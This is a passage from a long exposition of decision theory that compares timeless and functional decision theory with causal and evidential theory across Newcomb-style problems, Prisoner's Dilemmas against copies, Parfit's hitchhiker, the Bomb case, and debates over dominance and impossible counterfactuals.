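The tickle defence may not choose vanilla here. The agent feels no urge that she could use as evidence, so she has to rely on Eells's metatickle and use her own tentative decision instead. If leaning towards chocolate is as good a sign of the Chocolate Soda as eating chocolate would be, she becomes 90% sure of the million and then sees that vanilla would add $1,000. But if eating chocolate would still raise the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, she eats chocolate. It could easily raise it that much, because an unconscious desire can sway her up to the last moment.

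Newcomb's Soda also separates TDT from two rivals that could match its choices in earlier cases. An evidential agent with moderate self-knowledge could chew the gum and still take one box. But the stakes in Newcomb's Soda match those in Newcomb's Problem, so a remaining correlation strong enough to make her take one box would also make her eat chocolate. Nozick's mixture of evidential and causal utility also fails here, as it did in the smoking lesion problem.

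Yudkowsky put both problems, with the 90% figures, to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's Problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box. Two of them chose vanilla at once, while the third said chocolate, asked to reconsider, and switched to vanilla. Two of these three thought their answers were consistent, and one felt that they weren't but kept them. Yudkowsky admits that the sample is small. It also isn't neutral, because the people polled were friends of the theory's author. The poll is some evidence that people can find it natural to take one box and choose vanilla, but it isn't evidence that they are right to do so.

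### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The hidden state can also be another person's choice. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, without communicating, and each cares only about her own score. The table gives the score of the player choosing between the rows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 point more if she defects, so it strictly dominates. Two players who follow CDT both defect and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had cooperated.

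Yudkowsky claims in the abstract of his 2010 manuscript that TDT can lead to cooperation in this game, but the manuscript has no section on it. Altair analyses it. If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, both choices depend on one output, as they did for Andy and his copy. The agent scores 3 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so she cooperates, although defecting is dominant and her choice has no physical effect on her copy's.

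Yudkowsky and Altair connect this result with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality". Hofstadter argued that if all the players are fully rational and face the same situation, they will all reach the same answer, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. TDT gives the same advice when the players are exact copies. It also applies when a player isn't sure that her opponent thinks as she does, a possibility that Hofstadter sets aside.

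Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of Newcomb's Problem. An agent and her psychological twin each receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. The twin's cooperation corresponds to a full opaque box, and the twin's defection to an empty one. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. An FDT agent cooperates, and so does an agent who follows EDT without the tickle defence, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too. If her self-knowledge screens off her choice from her twin's, her cooperation is no longer such evidence, and she defects.

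Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a causal agent can cooperate too if she cares about her twin. Suppose each player values the other's points as much as her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a combined score of 6 and defecting gives 5. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2, so cooperation is now the dominant option. This is another explanation of why decent people cooperate, but it changes the problem, which stipulated that each player cares only about her own score.

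### An opponent who may not be a copy

Real opponents are rarely exact copies. Let m be the probability that the other player runs the same decision computation as the agent, and suppose that any other kind of player makes her choice independently. If those other players always defect, the expected scores under TDT are:

- cooperating: 3m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m
- defecting: 1 × m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1

The agent cooperates if m is greater than 1/3. If the other players always cooperate, the expected scores are:

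- cooperating: 3m + 3(1 − m) = 3
- defecting: 1 × m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

She now cooperates only if m is greater than 1/2. More generally, if they cooperate with probability q, she cooperates when m is greater than (1 + q)/(3 + q). The threshold rises with q because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. In Newcomb's Problem, taking both boxes gained $1,000 in both states, so a single ratio of stakes was enough to set the threshold.

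An agent who follows TDT defects if the other player's move is unrelated to her own, because m is then zero. Altair's example is a partner who is known to cooperate whatever happens. Defecting against him scores 5 and cooperating scores 3, so she takes advantage of him.

Altair compares TDT with computer programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself by checking whether its opponent's code is identical to its own. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described a more flexible program, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate even if their code differs, if they have enough time to search. The result relies on Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. But Slepnev's program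 also cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway, which Altair counts as a waste, so it doesn't implement TDT. When Altair wrote in 2013, it was an open question whether anyone could write a program that implements TDT in this setting.

The hard part for a human player is estimating m. Altair notes that people struggle to agree about the Prisoner's Dilemma largely because the usual story gives almost no information about the opponent. He thinks it is often reasonable to expect the opponent to reason similarly. With these payoffs, an agent would need to think it at least fairly likely that the two players' choices are linked before cooperating, and a vague resemblance, such as both having read some decision theory, may not be enough.

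### Groups of timeless agents

Critics have found odder results in groups where only some of the players follow TDT. Suppose a host picks two of three players at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either player which opponent it faces. Two of the three are TDT programs. A contestant designs the third, and the TDT programs can read its code before the game starts.

If the contestant submits another TDT program, all three cooperate and hers scores 3 whenever it plays. If she submits a program that always defects, each TDT program calculates that it is equally likely to face the other TDT program or the defector. Its expected score is 1.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The contestant's program therefore always faces a cooperator and scores 5. Even a contestant who followed TDT herself would have reason to submit the defector.

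A defender of TDT can reply that players who make the same move in this game don't get the same score. The plain defector scores 5, but a TDT program that defected would score only 1, because the other TDT programs would have defected too. The game therefore rewards the contestant's program for being a certain kind of program, and Yudkowsky claims the best results only for problems in which nothing about an agent matters except her decisions. This reply describes his claim fairly, but it also shows that the claim is narrower than it sounds, since other agents often do respond to how someone thinks.

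A second puzzle involves three agents who all follow TDT. Ann and Ben believe that they run the same computation, and all three believe that Cal's computation is unrelated to Ann's and Ben's. The host again picks two players at random. Cal sees no link between his choice and anyone else's, so he defects. Ann has an even chance of facing Ben or Cal, so she cooperates, because her expected score is 1.5 points if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. Ben does the same. Cal scores 5 in every game he plays. The three differ only in what they believe about how their computations are related. The outcome is consistent with those beliefs, but TDT does not specify which beliefs they should start with.

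Two TDT agents with different aims also might not settle on plain cooperation. If one has a stronger bargaining position, for example because the population contains many more agents of her kind, she might insist on defecting half of the time while the other always cooperates. She would then average 4 points and her partner 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point her partner would get if both defected. The argument for mutual cooperation is secure when the situation is symmetrical and each player can be sure that the other will do the same as she does. Without that symmetry, it is unclear what TDT recommends.

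### Parfit's hitchhiker

In all of these cases the agent chooses without knowing the state. Things become harder for TDT when she has already observed it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone whose car has broken down in a desert at midnight. A stranger drives up, and she promises him a reward if he takes her home. She can't lie convincingly, and she never does anything that would be worse for her. Once she is home, paying would be worse for her, so the stranger can tell that she won't pay, and he leaves her in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, the stranger is selfish. The rescue would cost him $20 in food and petrol, and he will make the trip only if he expects her to pay him $100.

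| | Driver rescues her | Driver leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay in town | Lives, loses $100 | Dies |
| Would refuse in town | Lives | Dies |

Refusing weakly dominates paying. By the time she has to choose, she is in town and only the left-hand column is still possible, so refusing leaves her $100 better off.

Under CDT, an agent who has reached town refuses to pay, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. She also refuses under EDT, with or without the tickle defence, because she already knows that the driver rescued her and paying would give her no more evidence of it. Her knowledge of the rescue completely screens it off from her act, as the tickle was supposed to do in Newcomb's Problem. EDT without the tickle defence thus recommends one-boxing in the original Newcomb's Problem but not paying the driver.

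TDT's recommendation depends on whether she holds her rescue fixed when she supposes that her computation has a different output. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver judges people correctly 90% of the time.

| | Rescue varies with the output | Rescue held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 × $999,900 = $899,910 | $999,900 |
| Refuse | 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

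If the rescue depends on the output of her decision procedure, she should pay, even if the driver is right only 50.01% of the time. If the rescue is fixed, that output doesn't affect its probability, so she should keep her $100.

An agent who follows TDT updates on what she observes, which suggests she holds the rescue fixed. Yudkowsky nevertheless seems to have wanted her to pay. He imagines an agent named Gloria, who works out what happens to people who make each possible decision and then makes the one with the best result. He says TDT agrees with Gloria whenever the agent fully understands the problem and her decisions are the only thing about her that affects the outcome. He treats the hitchhiker's problem as one Gloria can handle if the driver is an ideal predictor. With a more ordinary driver, Gloria "shrugs and says 'not applicable'", because some people blush more readily than others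 and some are wrong about their own honesty.

It isn't clear that the promise about Gloria covers even the case of the ideal driver. Yudkowsky's definition includes only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point, and a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never gets to town, so she never faces that decision. The missing formal algorithm might have settled how the agent should treat an observation such as having been rescued. Without it, the texts support two readings. The agent refuses if she updates on the rescue and keeps it fixed, but pays if she lets everything that depends on her output vary, including what she has already seen.

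FDT removes the ambiguity. Yudkowsky and Soares list the hitchhiker among the problems where their theory does better than both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent in town asks what would follow if her decision function returned "refuse" in this situation. The driver would probably have left her in the desert, so she pays.

### Transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent takes the contents of the opaque box and looks at them before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Out of a million people, 10,000 have found a million dollars, and 9,900 of those left the $1,000. When asked why, they say that if they were the sort of people who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires.

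Writers now usually present the problem with two transparent boxes. An agent who sees the million can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or just one for $1,000,000. Under both CDT and EDT, she should take the extra $1,000, and Gibbard and Harper thought it was obviously irrational not to.

TDT has the same two readings as before. If the agent updates on seeing the million and holds the contents fixed, she takes both boxes. If she lets the contents vary with her output and the predictor is 99% accurate, she again compares $990,000 with $11,000 and leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky writes that any "reflectively consistent" theory would recommend leaving it, meaning any theory whose followers would never wish that they followed a different one. He intended TDT to be reflectively consistent, so this is good evidence that he wanted it to recommend leaving the $1,000, but it doesn't show that the procedure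 he described would do so.

An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. As Schwarz explains, she can see the million, but her theory treats this as irrelevant and tells her to consider what would be in the box if FDT recommended taking both. He has her do the same when the right-hand box is visibly empty, in which case she walks away with nothing. (This assumes that the predictor forecasts one choice whatever she sees. If he only forecasts what she would do on seeing a million, she can safely take the $1,000 when the box is empty.)

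Schwarz considers such recommendations "insane". He also describes a man who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz says that under FDT the man should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He objects that the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. An FDT agent assesses refusal mostly by considering situations in which there is no blackmailer to refuse.

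FDT gives this advice only if the blackmailer very rarely blackmails people who would refuse to pay. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and he always blackmails people who would pay. Being someone who pays then costs $1, while being someone who refuses has an expected cost of $1,000,000 times the probability that he blackmails such a person by mistake. Refusing is therefore better only if that probability is below one in a million. If it is higher, an FDT agent would pay the dollar.

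In another of Schwarz's examples, which involves no predictor, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father once faced the same choice, and thinks there is a 50% chance that his father followed FDT in making it. Suppose he values a miserable life at 10, a childless one at 15, and never existing at 0. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 10. If it recommends not having them, there is a 50% chance that he was never born, so he expects 7.5. Following FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, even though he can hardly doubt that he exists. A causal agent in his position stays childless and gets 15.

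Schwarz points out more generally that when these agents can see what is in the box, a causal agent leaves with $1,000 more than an FDT agent, whether the box holds the million or is empty. He concedes that his verdict on blackmail is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

Yudkowsky replies that Gibbard and Harper judge the millionaires' choice by the theories they already hold. If every new theory had to agree with the old one about each choice, nobody could have grounds for changing theories. He would rather compare what happens to people who decide in different ways. He also uses the hitchhiker to show that the problem isn't contrived. The driver isn't trying to reward irrationality, and only wants to avoid spending $20 on someone who won't pay him back.

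This reply is stronger for the hitchhiker than for the boxes. Most people can see why it's useful to be someone who keeps promises, and many will feel that the hitchhiker owes the driver the $100. But that feeling may come from ordinary morality, which plays no part in the theory. With the transparent boxes, there is no promise to keep and no one to repay, and it is much harder to feel that leaving the $1,000 is sensible.

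### The Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill published a harsher case in 2019 as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and put nothing in either box if he predicted Left. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion. He left a note saying that he predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, so no one will ever predict her choices again.

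Neither option is dominant if the states are "bomb" and "no bomb", since Right is better if there is a bomb and Left saves $100 if there isn't. But she can see the bomb, so under both CDT and EDT she takes Right, paying $100 to survive.

An FDT agent takes Left. She supposes that her decision function outputs "Left" and concludes that the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb there. The expected cost of Left is then the value of her life divided by a trillion trillion, while Right costs $100. She would choose Right only if she valued her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

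MacAskill objects that an agent who takes Left knows she will burn to death and could avoid it by paying $100. Defenders of FDT reply that a person who would take Left almost never sees a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such people, about one burns and the others each save $100, so someone who had to choose a policy before knowing her situation would choose Left. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether an agent who sees the bomb should still choose as if she didn't know which of those people she is.

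For TDT, the answer again depends on how she treats her observation. If she holds the bomb fixed, she takes Right, but by the same reasoning she refuses to pay the driver in town. If she lets the bomb vary with her output, she pays the driver but also takes Left. Many people would like a theory that tells her to pay the driver and avoid the bomb. Neither way of treating the observation does both, so supporters of such a theory would have to find some other difference between the two cases.

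### The verdicts side by side

The EDT column in the table below assumes that the agent's self-knowledge completely screens off her act from the state. In the last three rows, the agent has already observed the state. An FDT agent would pay the driver, leave the $1,000 and take Left.

| Case | Dominant option | CDT | EDT with the tickle defence | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Problem, with a predictor who extrapolates her decision | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
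| Chewing gum | Chew | Chew | Chew | Chew |
| Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla, though the unconscious desire makes screening off doubtful | Vanilla |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copy | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unrelated player | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Refuse (only weakly dominant before the rescue) | Refuse | Refuse | Disputed: refuse if the rescue is fixed, pay if it varies |
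| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Disputed: both if the contents are fixed, one if they vary |
| Bomb, bomb visible | Right (neither before she looks) | Right | Right | Disputed: Right if the bomb is fixed, Left if it varies |

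## Whether timeless decision theory breaks the dominance principle or redefines it

When an agent who follows TDT takes one box, she turns down two-boxing, which pays $1,000 more in both columns of the payoff table. This violates the dominance principle, because she knows that her choice has no causal effect on the contents of the opaque box. But she still takes the option she ranks higher, since she calculates a higher expected payoff for one-boxing.

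Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to TDT, argue that dominance means something different under each theory and that an FDT agent never takes an option that is dominated in FDT's sense.

### A notion of dominance for every theory

A causal decision theorist argues that two-boxing dominates by changing the agent's act and holding fixed everything the act would not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is how CDT compares options, so the dominance argument restates CDT without supporting it. They compare the procedure to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336.

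Their own version of dominance holds constant what they call subjunctive dependencies. Something depends subjunctively on the agent's decision function if it would have been different had the function's output been different. Accurate predictions of the agent's act depend on the function in this way, as does anything the act causes. Option A then dominates option B if switching the output from B to A "is sometimes better (and never worse)". They also give a version for EDT, in which A dominates B if A has the higher conditional expected value. Under that version, refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test for choosing between theories.

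The evidential version of dominance only restates EDT's ranking of the options. Any theory could define dominance by its own ranking, and its followers would then never choose a dominated option. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a joke theory, "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. They would never take a dominated option if "dominates" meant "comes earlier in the alphabet".

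This definition also makes dominance depend on probabilities, when its appeal was that the agent didn't need them. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing would "dominate" under EDT. With a 50.01% accurate predictor, two-boxing would, because it is worth $500,900 and one-boxing is worth $500,100. In the ordinary sense, two-boxing dominates however accurate the predictor is.

The version for FDT sounds more like ordinary dominance, because "never worse" suggests a comparison in every state. But if we read it that way, it favours one-boxing only when the predictor is perfect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of Newcomb's Problem, chance determines whether the prediction is accurate, independently of the agent's decision function. If the prediction is accurate, switching from one box to both costs her $999,000. If it is inaccurate, switching gains her $1,001,000. With a 99% accurate predictor,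 switching makes her worse off on average, but not in every state, so neither option dominates.

### Dominance with a stricter condition

Followers of TDT do obey a form of the dominance principle, which is to take a dominant option when the output of one's decision computation makes no difference to which state holds. The proof is the same as for CDT, since each state then has the same weight under every option. An agent can apply this principle without knowing any probabilities, and if she does, she will chew the gum and choose vanilla in Newcomb's Soda.

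The three theories therefore have parallel principles, which differ in the kind of independence they require.

| | What the state must be independent of | Is the full or empty box independent? | Is the gene independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The act, probabilistically | Only if self-knowledge screens off the act | Only if self-knowledge screens off the act |
| CDT | The act, causally | Yes | Yes |
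| TDT | The output of the decision computation | Not if the predictor extrapolates her decision | Yes |

TDT's condition is stricter than CDT's, because anything the agent's act affects also depends on the output that produces the act. The dominance principle therefore applies to fewer problems under TDT. In Newcomb's Problem, this removes the dominance argument for two-boxing but provides no argument for one-boxing, so the agent still has to compare expected utilities.

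TDT breaks the causal dominance principle but keeps a narrower one. A defender of TDT can point out that CDT also rejects some options that are better in every column. According to CDT, the moviegoer should pay the extortionist because the condition of her windshield depends on what she does. The defender says that the contents of the opaque box likewise depend on what the agent chooses. A causal theorist will answer that the moviegoer can still affect what happens to her windshield, while the contents of the box are already fixed. They disagree about which kind of dependence matters, and no definition of dominance can settle that.

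The replacement principle is harder to accept when the agent can see the state. An FDT agent who sees a million dollars in a transparent box still thinks the contents depend on her decision function, so under this principle she needn't take the extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also overstate their case when they call causal dominance a mere restatement of CDT. Someone could accept the dominance principle and reject CDT's advice in problems where no option dominates, such as Death in Damascus. Spencer and Wells reject the principle but still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a case where they think the best option is causally dominated. Spencer and Wells think the same of the left-handed presses in the Semi-Frustrater. Even if causal dominance has exceptions, Newcomb's Problem need not be one of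 them.

### The argument from impossible worlds

Yudkowsky has a separate argument against the way causal theorists compare options, which is that they imagine a world that could not exist:

1. The same computation can't have different outputs in two places.
2. A causal decision theorist who supposes that she takes one box, while holding the prediction fixed, imagines that it does.
3. An agent shouldn't base her choice on a world that she knows to be inconsistent.
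4. So she shouldn't compare her options in this way.

The argument is clearest for Andy and his copy. Suppose they both follow CDT, so each takes both boxes. When Andy considers taking one box while holding his copy's choice fixed, he imagines a world in which one computation has two different outputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* excludes such worlds by treating implementations of the same function as having identical results "even counterfactually".

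Line 1 is hard to dispute, given how Yudkowsky uses the word "computation". He means a calculation with all its inputs fixed, such as 678 × 987, whereas an algorithm such as "multiply by X" can have many outputs because X can vary. Machines can malfunction, so the claim is only that two working machines can't get different answers to the same calculation.

This exception makes line 2 doubtful. A causal theorist can suppose that a stray signal makes Andy press the button for one box, although his computation output "both boxes", and this scenario is strange but consistent. Yudkowsky offers the causal theorist a similar defence, in which an outside force that the predictor didn't foresee presses the button for one box. The agent then gets nothing, as CDT predicted.

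In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal theorists need to imagine anything impossible. When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he supposes that her decision function outputs "one box", and that the predictor has made a mistake if the opaque box is empty. He says that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly don't involve impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

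This is a good reply for ordinary predictors, who do make mistakes, but it is less convincing for an exact copy. If Andy's computation outputs "one box" and his copy ran it without a fault, the copy took one box too. The causal theorist must therefore suppose that one of them malfunctioned or that they didn't run the same computation. Andy would then judge one-boxing by a world in which something went wrong, although he expects both himself and his copy to work properly.

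Yudkowsky adds that an agent who follows TDT can check her predictions by trying the other option. If she takes both boxes once out of curiosity, she will probably find the opaque box empty, as she predicted. A causal agent who is about to take both boxes thinks that taking only one would bring her nothing. But if she tries it out of curiosity, the predictor will probably have foreseen this, and she will find a million dollars. Yudkowsky admits that no such trial can decide between the theories, because they differ on what would result from decisions the agent doesn't make. The causal agent can also expect to find the million when she experiments, and she will say that taking both boxes would have brought her $1,000 more.

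He also describes a bet meant to show that holding the prediction fixed can cost an agent money. A third button takes both boxes and bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of 100 games. If a causal agent uses that figure for her own game, the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But anyone who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty and lose the $100. To avoid this, the agent has to notice that she is about to two-box and revise her probabilities before she chooses. If she then thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, the bet is worth −$95 and she presses the ordinary button for both boxes. The example is therefore an objection only to a hasty causal agent who doesn't take her own leanings into account.

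### Whether TDT avoids impossible worlds

Line 3 of the argument also threatens TDT because, as Yudkowsky concedes, a TDT agent imagines impossible outputs too. He replies that the TDT agent doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible, while a causal agent can see that the world she imagines is impossible. He compares the TDT agent to mathematicians before they had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false, but now that they have the proof, supposing it false leads to visible contradictions.

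That answer seems to fail for an agent who has read about TDT, follows it, and knows that she will take one box. Yudkowsky replies that she doesn't know this as a logical fact if she admits any possibility that more thinking would change her mind. But a causal agent can use the same argument. If Andy admits a tiny possibility that his copy malfunctioned, he doesn't know that the world he imagines is impossible either.

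By 2017 the argument had changed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent named Fiona who is almost certain that she will take one box but still considers what would follow if her function output "both boxes". They compare this to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. By the standard of Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript, that question supposes something mathematicians already know to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the worlds imagined by FDT and CDT both contain impossibilities, and write that "the only difference is a practical one". If so, line 3 can't favour FDT over CDT, and the case for FDT has to rest on how well its followers do.

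They also answer the charge that FDT agents wrongly believe they can control mathematics. A causal agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act, yet she chooses by imagining several. They argue that any objection in principle to controlling a function's output would also apply to controlling one's own act.

The two cases are less alike than this suggests, because a different output for the same function and input conflicts with logic, while a different act conflicts only with the actual past or the laws of physics. A world with a slightly different past is not contradictory. Philosophers have detailed accounts of what it means to suppose a different act, such as Stalnaker's nearest possible worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of what it means to suppose a different output, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

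### What would follow from a different output

Schwarz explains the difficulty by looking at how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this reading, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

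The same trouble appears in an algorithm for updateless decision theory, a relative of TDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) examined it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for a proof that if the agent takes some option, that outcome follows. It returns the first option for which it finds such a proof.

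Suppose a researcher uses the algorithm to evaluate the choices of a trivial program that always outputs "Low". The outputs "High", "Medium" and "Low" would bring 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The algorithm can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the algorithm can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the outcome is 3. It may therefore return "Medium" as the best choice, although "High" is better.

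The algorithm does better when it evaluates itself. Suppose there were a proof that it will not choose some option. Then there would also be a proof that this option leads to the best outcome, so the algorithm would choose it, which is a contradiction. If the underlying mathematics is consistent, no such proof exists. This makes Yudkowsky's idea precise, because the algorithm can't establish in advance which of the outputs it considers are impossible.

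But this solution applies to few cases. It requires a device that can always determine whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do. It also requires a proof of the exact outcome, and there is none if the predictor is right only 99% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that nobody had a satisfactory account of these suppositions, and they weren't sure that one exists.

Schwarz adds that the suppositions seem to make an agent's probabilities incoherent. When she supposes that her function has a different output, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that it doesn't have that output. She would then be certain of some premises and also certain that a consequence of them is false. A theorem of Joyce's derives the maximising of expected utility from conditions on rational preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem covers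 FDT, but Schwarz objects that it assumes coherent probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. An FDT agent only needs to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. This is easier than supposing arbitrary falsehoods, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

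The comparison with mathematicians helps an agent who is still unsure of her own output, but it doesn't explain how Fiona should reason when she is practically certain of hers. The point about human skill is better, but someone who thinks "if I were going to take both boxes, the predictor would have known" may only be supposing that she were a different sort of person, which is much more ordinary than supposing that a false theorem were true.

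Schwarz suggests building the theory on an ordinary supposition, with the agent asking what would happen if she were the kind of agent who takes both boxes. Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To imagine a different prediction, they say, she would still have to imagine that function giving a different output.

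Their objection seems too hasty when the predictor examines the agent. If she had been a two-boxer when he examined her, he would have left the opaque box empty, and no function would have needed an impossible output. The two proposals give different advice when no one has examined anyone. Suppose two players on distant planets independently arrived at the same decision function. If one had used a different function, the other would still have used hers. So on the ordinary supposition each should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while under FDT each cooperates. The impossible supposition is needed mainly for cases like this one.

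It is also unclear how much else the agent should suppose is different when she supposes a different output. Schwarz asks whether FDT would still recommend chewing gum if it recommended two-boxing. If it wouldn't, an agent might have to take one box partly because of what would happen to gum-chewers. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula limits this by changing only the output for one set of beliefs and observations, and then following the arrows in a diagram. But their theory includes no general method for drawing the diagram, so the agent has to be given it.

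### When two processes carry out the same computation

According to MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, an agent should choose the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". The agent therefore needs some way to recognise an instance. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she could do this if an opponent's program were written in an unfamiliar programming language, or if its author had disguised how it works. A description of the world in terms of molecules also does not identify the algorithms that the molecules carry out.

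MacAskill, who devised the Bomb thought experiment, doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines do the same calculation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator does a different calculation from the ordinary one. If it means "positive" there, the two do the same calculation and write the answer differently, even though the foreign calculator's physical workings are the same in both cases.

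A defender can reply that the agent doesn't need to settle this. Whatever the sign means, anyone who knows one machine's display can work out the other's, and a different sum would have changed both. The agent can draw arrows from the sum to both displays and note that one reverses the sign. Her decision depends on whether the other process would have had a different result if hers had, not on whether the two should be called by the same name.

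But that reply weakens the argument from impossible worlds, because line 1 is certain only for processes that perform exactly the same computation. Yudkowsky often uses a looser standard. In his gum story, one carrier works out whether Mary should chew gum and another whether Norman should. He says these are in a sense the same computation, since each person could replace the name with "I". By his own definition they are different, because their inputs differ. The same goes for the simulated Andys in rooms with walls of different colours. We can reasonably expect them to choose alike, but it would not be a contradiction if one of them didn't.

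Yudkowsky's argument can therefore show that a causal agent imagines something unlikely, but it can't show that what she imagines is impossible unless the two processes match exactly, which hardly ever happens outside thought experiments.

### Predictors who sometimes err

With a 99% accurate predictor, one in a hundred people who take one box finds it empty, so a causal agent can imagine this happening to her without contradiction. Yudkowsky therefore extends his principle from impossible worlds to improbable ones, and says that an agent should reduce the probability of a world she knows to be improbable.

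A causal theorist can agree with that as a rule about belief. If she learned that she was going to take one box, she would expect to find the million. She holds the prediction fixed when she compares her options because her act can't change it, not because she thinks a mistaken prediction is likely. For fallible predictors, this leads back to the original dispute about which probabilities an agent should use to choose.

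Yudkowsky includes those probabilities in his diagram through the arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He points out that mathematicians already accept probabilistic links between calculations. In one test for prime numbers, a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing a single round, and less than a one in a million chance of passing ten independent rounds. A quick calculation can therefore be very good evidence about the result of a slow one, even if it isn't certain to match.

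Yudkowsky has doubts about this device because chains of causes differ from chains of proofs. Knowing the first event in a chain of causes usually leaves some doubt about the last, which learning about the events in between can reduce. But someone who knows that the first statement in a chain of proofs is true, and knows every implication, can be certain of the last. A diagram that mixes the two kinds of chain may misrepresent one of them. Yudkowsky says he would abandon the device if someone showed that it gives a high probability to a world the agent can know is improbable.

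Soares and Fallenstein give a simple example of an imperfect match. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. If the opponent's move depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, her expected payoffs are:

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
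- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She should cooperate, as she should with any opponent who matches her more than 75% of the time. The diagram is easy to draw here because the description of the opponent refers to the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein see no general way to draw it for an opponent whose reasoning merely resembles hers, or who relies on a rough idea of how she thinks.

MacAskill objects that FDT draws a sharp line through a gradual series of predictors. The series runs from a predictor who only looks at an outward sign, such as the player's age, to one who works through the player's whole decision. An FDT agent must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing somewhere in the series, and he thinks any switching point would be arbitrary.

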